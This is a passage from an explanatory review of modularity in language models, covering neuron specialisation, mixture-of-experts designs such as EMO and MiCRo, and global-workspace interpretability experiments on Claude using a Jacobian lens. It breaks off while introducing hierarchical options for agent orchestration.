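| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

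The overall averages were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the within-domain average falls to about 19, which is still much higher than the average across domains.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might only reflect what the prompts are about. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the separation between kinds of reasoning comes with the ability to do the tasks, though a comparison with one weak model is limited evidence.

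Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons protect each skill from interference while the model learns the others. This is close to the original argument for separate experts, made in 1991. They did not test this explanation. Their ablations show that the tasks in a domain depend on certain neurons, but they do not show that those neurons would be enough for the tasks with the other 99.9% switched off.

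### When the right division is known

Nobody knows the correct way to divide ordinary text among modules, so it is hard to say how far a trained model falls short of it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by inventing tasks with a known division. In the simplest version, each example has two inputs and a label $c$ that indicates which rule applies:

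$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

If rule 1 is a sum and rule 2 a difference, the inputs 5 and 3 give 8 or 2, depending on the label. Other versions used sequences, with rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and every modular system had exactly one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four types:

- **Monolithic.** A single network receives the inputs and the label.
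- **Modular.** Each module receives everything and produces an answer and a confidence score, which sets its weight in the final output.
- **Modular, routed by label.** The weights depend only on the label, so the inputs cannot distract the system from the information that matters for routing.
- **Perfectly specialised.** The researchers assign one module to each rule, and training only has to teach the modules their rules.

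The perfectly specialised system performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. It also learned faster. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. Routing by label helped, but even then training rarely produced the right division, and the problem grew with the number of rules.

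Mittal and colleagues measured two kinds of failure separately. Let $R$ be the number of rules, all equally common, and $p(m)$ the average share of the output that module $m$ contributes. One of their measures of collapse looks at the least-used module:

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

One of their measures of specialisation uses mutual information, $I(m;r)$, which is high when knowing the rule tells you which module is active:

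$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}.$$

Lower is better for both. Here are the values for three possible outcomes with four rules and four modules:

| Outcome | Collapse, $C$ | Lack of specialisation, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module is equally likely to act on every rule | 0 | 1 |

In the third case the load is perfectly even and the modules have not specialised at all. Mittal and colleagues did not use load balancing but suggest it as a possible remedy. Load balancing should reduce $C$, but it does not guarantee a lower $S$, as Nandakumar and colleagues showed with small transformers.

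The experiments favoured the modular systems in some ways, since there was a fresh example for every training step and the number of modules was always right. But Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, so better training might close part of the gap. The results are good evidence that a useful division can exist and that ordinary training can miss it. It is harder to infer how much a language model would gain from the right division, because text does not come with a list of rules.

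### Dividing the training data by label

The most direct remedy is to decide on the division before training. In Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025), developers sort the training data into domains such as mathematics or biomedical text, train a separate expert on each, and merge the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. Because each expert learned its domain independently, it can also work without the others.

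Wang and colleagues, who trained EMO, object that this requires a domain label for all the training data. Labels are hard to obtain and often ambiguous. For example, a page on the statistics of drug trials could belong to mathematics or medicine. The list of domains is also fixed once training starts, so someone who later needs a model for tax law can get one only if one of the original domains covers it. Wang and colleagues add that fixed domains limit the performance of the complete model.

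Bhagia and Min, two of the three EMO developers who make this criticism, also worked on FlexOlmo. But the EMO experiments compare EMO with standard mixtures of experts and dense models, not with Branch-Train-MiX or FlexOlmo, so they do not measure how much fixed domains reduce performance.

ModuleFormer, an earlier model, avoided the need for labels by adding a loss term that strengthened the statistical link between tokens and experts. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, but their version performed no better than a standard model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

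### One pool of experts per document

EMO also needs no labels, and uses the boundaries between documents instead. Most documents stay on one subject, so a model that processes each document with a limited set of experts has a reason to keep related knowledge together. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert, and runs eight per token. During training, a layer processes a document as follows:

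1. The router calculates a probability for each of the 127 experts at every token.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over the whole document.
3. The training program draws a pool size $d$ at random, from 8 to 127.
4. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
5. At each token, the layer sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
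6. The token uses the experts with the highest remaining probabilities, along with the shared expert.

A smaller case shows the effect. Take four experts, a pool of two, one expert per token, and a document of only two tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.25 |

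Experts 1 and 3 form the pool. The first token uses expert 1, as it would have anyway. The second token would have used expert 4, but now goes to expert 3, with a weight of 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. Expert 3 therefore gets more training on this kind of document, while expert 4 gets none from this document.

Because the average covers the whole document, the pool contains some information about later tokens. Expert choice has the same problem, but the leak should be much smaller here because all tokens in a document share one pool, and the choice of which of the 127 experts to include can carry at most 127 bits per layer for the whole text.

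The pool size controls how strict the division is. With a pool of eight, all tokens in a document would have to use the same experts, and with a pool of 127 the model would be an ordinary mixture of experts. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed size of 32. In a shorter training run, this version scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but only 33.6% with all of them, so the model had become dependent on one pool size. Training with random pool sizes raised these scores to 37.0% and 38.1%, and also improved results with 8, 16 or 64 experts.

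Balancing load within micro-batches interfered with the pool and made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues switched to the global balancing that Qiu and colleagues had proposed.

### How well EMO works in parts and as a whole

To build a smaller model for one subject, Wang and colleagues ran sample questions through EMO, averaged the router's probabilities, and kept the experts with the highest averages in each layer. One sample prompt containing a few worked examples was enough. The reduced models lost only 1 to 3 points, while reduced versions of a standard model lost 10 to 15. The full standard model scored about 42% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points leaves it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not prevent this loss.

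For example, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes a question about how much Tom pays in a year for four car washes a month at 15 dollars each. With eight experts per layer, the standard model produced a string of numbers and equals signs. EMO with eight experts calculated the monthly cost, 60 dollars, and stopped. With 32 experts, it multiplied by 12 and got the right answer.

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts they used. In the standard model, the groups mostly reflected grammar, while EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. EMO's specialisation by subject is stronger than what the earlier studies found in standard models, and a removal test supports it.

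The complete model pays a small price. These are the scores after training on a trillion tokens:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests of written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues say EMO matches the standard model, which is slightly generous because it is behind on four of the five benchmarks. The gap on GSM8K is about 25 of its 1,319 problems and could be partly noise. But the shorter runs of 130 billion tokens show the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on everything else, so the drop in performance is probably real.

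The benefit also depends on having a specific subject. When reduced to 32 or 8 experts, EMO matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch on MMLU's named subjects, but it did worse than them on "other", the category for questions that fit nowhere else. Wang and colleagues leave "other" out of their averages because it is not a single subject. That seems fair, and the weak result is what one would expect if each group of experts holds only part of the model's knowledge.

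It may not be necessary to train this way from the beginning. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had already seen a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the last 50 billion. Its MMLU scores, with different numbers of experts per layer, were as follows:

| When the pool rule applied | 8 experts | 16 | 32 | 64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 36.1 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
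| Last 50 billion tokens only | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 41.3 | 42.3 |

The late version lost 3.5 points with a quarter of its experts, so about 5% of the training had removed most of the weakness. This is somewhat surprising because Qiu and colleagues found evidence that routing patterns form early and are hard to change.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether developers can update a module separately. They trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the complete model in place of the original experts. The complete model improved, but did not do as well as the updated group by itself. They describe this result as preliminary.

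### Four experts modelled on brain networks

MiCRo, the model that AlKhamissi and colleagues describe in "Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners", takes its division from neuroscience. AlKhamissi and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Each layer has four experts, named after the functions of four networks in the human brain:

| Expert | Intended work |
|---|---|
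| Language | Processing words and grammar |
| Logic | Mathematics and other demanding formal problems |
| Social | Beliefs, intentions and emotions |
| World | General knowledge, events, and spatial and causal reasoning |

AlKhamissi and colleagues start with a small language model that someone else has trained. They make four copies of every layer, including its attention step, and add a router that sends each token to one copy. Each copy can still use information from the whole text through attention, but its feed-forward network processes only the tokens sent to it. The four copies are identical at first, so all the differences between them come from training.

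Training has three stages:

1. **Training the experts.** The researchers assembled 3,055 examples, about a thousand each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers to most of them, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence of the answers to one of the four experts. Those labels determine which expert processes each token, and only the experts' weights change. Language has no examples of its own, because every answer contains sentences that GPT-4o can assign to it.
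2. **Training the router.** With everything else frozen, the router learns from the same examples which expert to use. It no longer receives the labels and learns only from errors in predicting the next token. In this stage it blends two experts per token, which worked better than using one.
3. **Training the whole model.** All the weights change, on 939,000 general examples of instructions and answers, again without labels.

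The last stage uses about 300 times as many examples as the first and has no explicit constraint keeping the experts distinct, but routing hardly changed during it. Mathematical text still went mostly to the logic expert and emotional text to the social one. In a separate check, people had rated 1,000 short sentences for how much they described mental states, and these ratings correlated at 0.7 with the probability the router assigned to the social expert.

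AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed one expert at a time. Removing the logic expert substantially lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Accuracy on both rose slightly when they removed the social expert, which suggests that the router had been sending some tokens to the wrong expert. Removing the language expert lowered scores on nearly every test. On BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, no single expert accounted for the results, because many of the tasks drew on several experts.

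The same method can steer the model. If only the language and logic experts remain, its answer to someone with a personal problem becomes analytical and loses its empathy. Keeping the social expert instead of the logic expert makes the answer more empathetic and less analytical. AlKhamissi and colleagues show this with individual examples but don't report how reliably it works.

They compared MiCRo with two other models that started from the same base and trained on the same data. One is dense, with a single copy of each layer. The other has four copies and a router, but no training stage that assigns them different work. The last column is the plain average of the eight benchmarks they report:

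| Base model | Version | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Dense | 36.8 | 29.7 | 41.5 |
| | Four copies, unspecialised | 30.5 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Dense | 58.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| | Four copies, unspecialised | 51.6 | 45.2 | 51.1 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

The specialised experts clearly did better than the unspecialised copies. But in both sizes MiCRo recovered only about half of what the model lost by being divided, and the dense version stores only one copy of each layer. The case for MiCRo therefore depends more on being able to see and adjust what its experts do than on accuracy.

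The method also failed on some models when the experts were only feed-forward networks with a common attention step, as in most mixtures of experts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama specialised as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family did not. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested MiCRo on a base model larger than 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether it would work at the sizes companies use.

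### What the removal tests establish

Researchers use "modular" for all of these results, although they support different claims:

| Model | Structurally separate parts | Evidence of specialisation | Parts usable alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided models (Han and colleagues) | No | Ablation hurts the same domain most | Not tested |
| Standard mixture of experts (EMO's baseline) | Separate feed-forward networks | Token groups based on grammar | No, large losses |
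| EMO | Separate feed-forward networks | Token groups based on subject | Yes, in groups |
| MiCRo | Separate copies of whole layers | Routing and ablation | Only examples, with the language expert kept |

EMO has the best evidence for independent use, but its modules don't work entirely alone, because a reduced model still includes all the attention layers, the router and the shared expert. No single expert is a working language model, and EMO's useful units are groups of experts that vary with the subject. Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo build independence into training from the start, but this requires fixing the domains.

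Better routing alone does not show that a model's parts can work independently. *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that compares each token with a running average of all tokens. It calls the resulting experts more modular because the boundaries between them follow linguistic structure more closely. Average accuracy rose by 0.67 to 1.77 points over standard routers, but these scores are for complete models. A router can also sort tokens neatly even if every task still needs most of the experts.

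MiCRo's ablations have a different limitation. Of the 1,027 examples that AlKhamissi and colleagues chose for logic, 627 were mathematics problems, and the first two stages taught the logic expert to handle such text and the router to send it there. It is therefore unsurprising that removing that expert hurt mathematics. The ablations show that MiCRo's training succeeded, but they provide little evidence about whether language models without such training contain a logic module.

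The less predictable finding is that a division created with 3,055 examples survived training on 939,000 more. This did not happen in the larger models with a common attention step. The finding suggests that a division can be stable once it exists, even if ordinary training would not have produced it.

The ablations by Han and colleagues are much better evidence about models that nobody trained to separate their skills. The team chose neurons using one task and tested them on others, and neither the architecture nor the training had assigned those neurons to a domain. Their result is compatible with the collapse of the standard mixture of experts in the EMO tests, because a mathematics problem may depend heavily on a few neurons that language tasks hardly use and still need thousands of others spread across the network.

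## Sharing information between parts: the global workspace

Specialised parts are of little use if they cannot share their results. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve how many legs a spider has. If different parts do these two jobs, the second part needs the first part's result in a form it can use.

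Parts can share information through direct connections between every pair, but the number of connections grows quickly. Ten parts need 90 one-way channels, and an eleventh adds 20 more. With a shared store, each part needs one channel for writing and one for reading, so ten parts need 20 channels and an eleventh adds two. But all the parts have to use a common format, as the knowledge sources did on Hearsay-II's blackboard, and the store can also fill up with material that most parts do not need. Global workspace theory, which began as an account of the human brain, describes a store that stays small because the parts compete to put anything in it.

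### The theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons could implement it. As Dehaene and Naccache summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so that any processor can act on it. Someone who recognises a face in a crowd can say the person's name, wave, or cross the street to avoid them, because the result has reached the systems for speech, movement and planning.

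In the neuronal version, cells with long-range connections amplify the selected information, keep it active and share it across the cortex. The theory makes two predictions that experimenters can check:

- **Ignition.** When a person notices a stimulus, brain activity increases suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads widely. A stimulus too weak to notice produces a local response that soon dies away. Right at the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes has one effect and sometimes the other, with little in between.
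- **Limited capacity.** The workspace handles one thing at a time. People who are concentrating on a task can fail to see someone in a gorilla costume, and attending to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds.

Engineers have borrowed this account, though not all neuroscientists accept it. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues designed networks in which specialised modules compete to write to a small shared memory that all the modules then read.

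A standard transformer has no separate workspace component. Each layer adds its output to a shared store, the residual stream, without competing for a place in it. A transformer would have a workspace only if a small part of the residual stream's contents played a role that the rest did not.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They test only how the model uses the information in it and take no position on subjective experience. Neuroscientists often treat the ability to report something as a sign that it has entered the workspace, so the team searched for vectors that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

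Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream in the middle of the model affects the residual stream at the end. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, which gives the change in each number of the final vector per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts.

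Averaging across prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one text. Suppose moving the vector slightly in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9 in one prompt and has no effect in nine others. Moving it in a second direction raises the score by 0.3 in all ten. The averages are 0.09 and 0.3, so the lens links "spider" mainly to the second direction.

To read a vector from the middle of the model, the researchers skip the remaining layers and use the matrix in their place:

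$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The output ranks words by how strongly the vector would, on average, incline the model to say them. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats the vector as if it had reached the last layer. This works well near the end of the model, but the output becomes hard to interpret in earlier layers.

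Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector $v_i$ that belongs to one token. The J-space is the set of all points that a few of these vectors can produce together:

$$h_{\text{J}} = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ above zero}.$$

The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less. This limit is needed because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unlimited combination might reproduce almost any vector. The J-space component of a vector in the model is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder lies outside it.

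They also needed a way to exchange one concept for another. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of the source and target concepts in a vector $h$, the exchange is

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

If there are 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", this removes 4 units of "Spanish" and adds 4 of "French". Everything unrelated to those two directions stays the same.

### Reports and side tasks

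When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. Replacing it with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". We should expect some effect like this, because the lens selects vectors by their influence on what the model says.

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity on prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and split each resulting vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing one concept's J-space component with another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same strength.

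In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When the side task was to work out $3^2 - 2$, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

Over many trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared often when the model was told to think about it, and less often when the model was told to ignore it. Some of this is probably priming, because mentioning a concept could evoke it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. Priming does not explain the arithmetic as easily, since neither nine nor seven was in the prompt.

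### Intermediate results

The lens also showed "spider" in the middle layers when the model completed the sentence about the animal that spins webs. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the model was completing a couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme before the line began. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned word had affected the word before it.

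Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 questions that each had one unstated step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer, which supports the two-step explanation. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", exchanging it might change the answer directly, but then the two exchanges should take effect at about the same depth.

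The team then built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept. The J-space component held 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers kept the related J-space values fixed. Most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space in later layers.

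A workspace also has to make one result available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China" inside the model while it answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have changed them all.

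The full test gave more mixed results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The exchange produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the lens vectors for those words, but Gurnee and colleagues could not tell which.

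### What does not need the workspace

The theory predicts that well-practised operations can run without the workspace. The researchers tested this with passages in Spanish, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" while the model did several tasks that depend on the language:

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
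| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an added French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed to match the exchange on nearly every trial, while the model's output on the last two tasks hardly changed. "Spanish" was present in the J-space during every task, so a concept's presence there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

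The exchange covered only the tokens of the question, so a model continuing the passage could still draw on the Spanish words and on whatever the J-space held at their positions. The researchers addressed this limitation in an experiment on line length by making the exchange at every position.

To continue a text with a fixed line width, a model has to track the number of characters in each line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model had to report the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although no number appeared in its output. The results were similar across eleven passages. The model seems to hold the line length in a form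 that controls line breaks, and to produce a second version in the J-space when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

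Across 14 tasks, the ablated model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, and fell below an intact Haiku 4.5 on all of these. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read written results back from the context and so had less to hold in the J-space.

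The boundary between the two groups is hard to explain. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts as something that does not need the J-space, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with written answers, also dropped well below Haiku's. Choosing an answer from a list may require less than producing one.

Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They suggest that a language model's tasks could be defined as "automatic" if they do not depend on it. But under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks survive ablation of the J-space would be true whatever the experiment found. The list of tasks that did and did not survive is better evidence than the label "automatic".

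### How much it holds

The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream at every layer measured. It had meaningful contents only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In that range, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once.

Twenty-five items seems like a lot for a workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were different words for the same thing. For instance, after Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

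The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present across all the workspace layers at any point, with one or two in any single layer. The total did not grow as the list went on. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could only display as a set of members. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

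Even the figure of six depends on the method. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, point out that the lens only covers concepts with a single token of their own. The lens would miss "sheepdog" if it has no such token, which would make the capacity look too small. It could also count "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" separately if each has a token, which would make the capacity look too large because they express nearly the same idea.

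### Whether the contents are broadcast

The model's weights suggest that J-space contents travel further than other information. In the workspace layers, the feed-forward networks amplified lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads, which carry information between positions, were also unusually good at copying J-space contents without distorting them.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the 1% of heads that did this best and repeated a test of whether the model could report an added concept. They told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and added a vector for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all its heads, but in only 9% without the selected ones. Removing the same number of random heads did not lower this rate. The damage was fairly specific, since removing the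 selected heads changed the model's next-word predictions at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a set of privileged representations, which it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form one system. The lens finds vectors that influence later output, so their wide effects are unsurprising, and each vector could have them through a different mechanism. The scores for the attention heads are averages, so they don't show whether any head carries the whole J-space or only a fragment of it. Better evidence for one system would be a common mechanism that controls what enters the J-space and takes account of what is already there. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what puts a concept into the J-space.

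### Differences from the brain's workspace

The theory's workspace connects specialised processors that work in isolation, but Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors in the rest of the model. Han and colleagues found some specialisation in other undivided models, in neurons for language or formal reasoning, but such neurons can still use information from elsewhere while they work. Without separate modules, it is also unclear what "broadcast to every module" would mean. This is probably the largest gap in explaining how parts share information, because the evidence describes the workspace much better than the parts that use it.

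**Ignition** has partial support. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the J-space. The Anthropic team responded with a new experiment, in which they replaced the name of a country with a mixture of two countries' input vectors:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences, with 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the model's representation moved gradually from country B to country A. From about 38% of the way through the model, the representation stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. For the most ambiguous mixtures, it settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

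This resembles ignition, and it begins at the depth where the J-space starts to have meaningful contents. But the entire residual vector switched in a similar way, and the J-space component became sharp only somewhat earlier. The experiment also made the model choose between two readings of the same word, which is different from unrelated contents competing for limited capacity.

Another experiment came closer to testing that competition. The model could keep two concepts in the J-space at the same position, but it did worse at multi-step arithmetic while holding a concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the drop moderate and say it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's.

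The J-space also lacks **dedicated units**. The neuronal theory predicts a special population of cells with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could do the same job.

They give more weight to recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions can keep information active without new input. A transformer passes each token through its layers once and has no loop to sustain activity between outputs.

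Two features of the model could partly substitute for loops. The first is depth, since successive layers can carry out successive steps. A network without loops can therefore imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper in the model, and 49 near the end.

The other is the text itself. Because each new token becomes part of the context, the model can continue a chain of reasoning for more steps than it has layers, though each pass adds only one token. Attention also lets later positions use what earlier layers computed at every previous position. A transformer therefore has less need than a brain to keep information active, and its workspace may change more abruptly.

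Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing how the J-space handles delays. In people, learning to connect two events separated by a second or two seems to require conscious access, while connecting events that overlap in time does not. In the test on Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, sequences that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. These preliminary results suggest that the J-space helps the model connect words across a delay, even though nothing like the brain's loops sustains it.

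A second test proposed by Dehaene and Naccache found that earlier and later layers have different roles. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The model seems to need the early representation to hold back an obvious answer, which Dehaene and Naccache compare to one of the roles of the prefrontal cortex.

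### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third invited response after seeing a draft of the work. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. They averaged over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and Anthropic's checks suggest that 25 is enough.

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
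|---|---|
| Exchanging an item before the model reports it | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept during another task | Moderate success |
| Distinct groups of early, middle and late layers | Similar, but less clear |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks | Replicated |
| Factual questions with an unstated step | Ambiguous |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

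Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he gives no firm opinion on whether it amounts to a global workspace. The replication's failures may come from mistakes or from using a weaker model than Claude.

The ambiguous result in the table matters because questions with an unstated step provide much of the evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning. On Qwen, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then combine "French" and "capital" in parallel without first identifying the country, and exchanging "France" would change the answer without any intermediate step. The difference in depth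 that Gurnee and colleagues measured makes this unlikely for Claude, but Nanda's questions could not rule it out for Qwen.

His team also found that the model's vocabulary affects what the lens shows. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens often showed these phrases when the model read puns, crossword clues or lines of verse without any context. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or keep a rhyme going, although this test used only two prompts of each kind. A model with a mostly English vocabulary may well represent the same uncertainty about meaning, but a lens that works one token at a time would have no single token to express it.

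## How an orchestrator delegates tasks to subagents

The orchestrator is the agent that splits the task and combines the results. Its subagents share no store like a transformer's residual stream, so one can use another's results only if something passes them on as text. Each subagent may also work for dozens of steps. The orchestrator therefore has a harder job than a router in a mixture-of-experts layer. It has to describe each piece of work, choose what the subagent will see, and judge what comes back.

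### Options and feudal learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with numerical rewards, studied long-running delegation well before today's language models. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh defined an option as a subprocess with three parts:

$$o = (\mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. Their best-known example is a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. An option for leaving by the east doorway can start anywhere in the room, moves the agent towards the doorway, and stops there.

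A controller that chooses among options can plan from doorway to doorway instead of from square to square. The value of choosing option $o$ in state $s$ is

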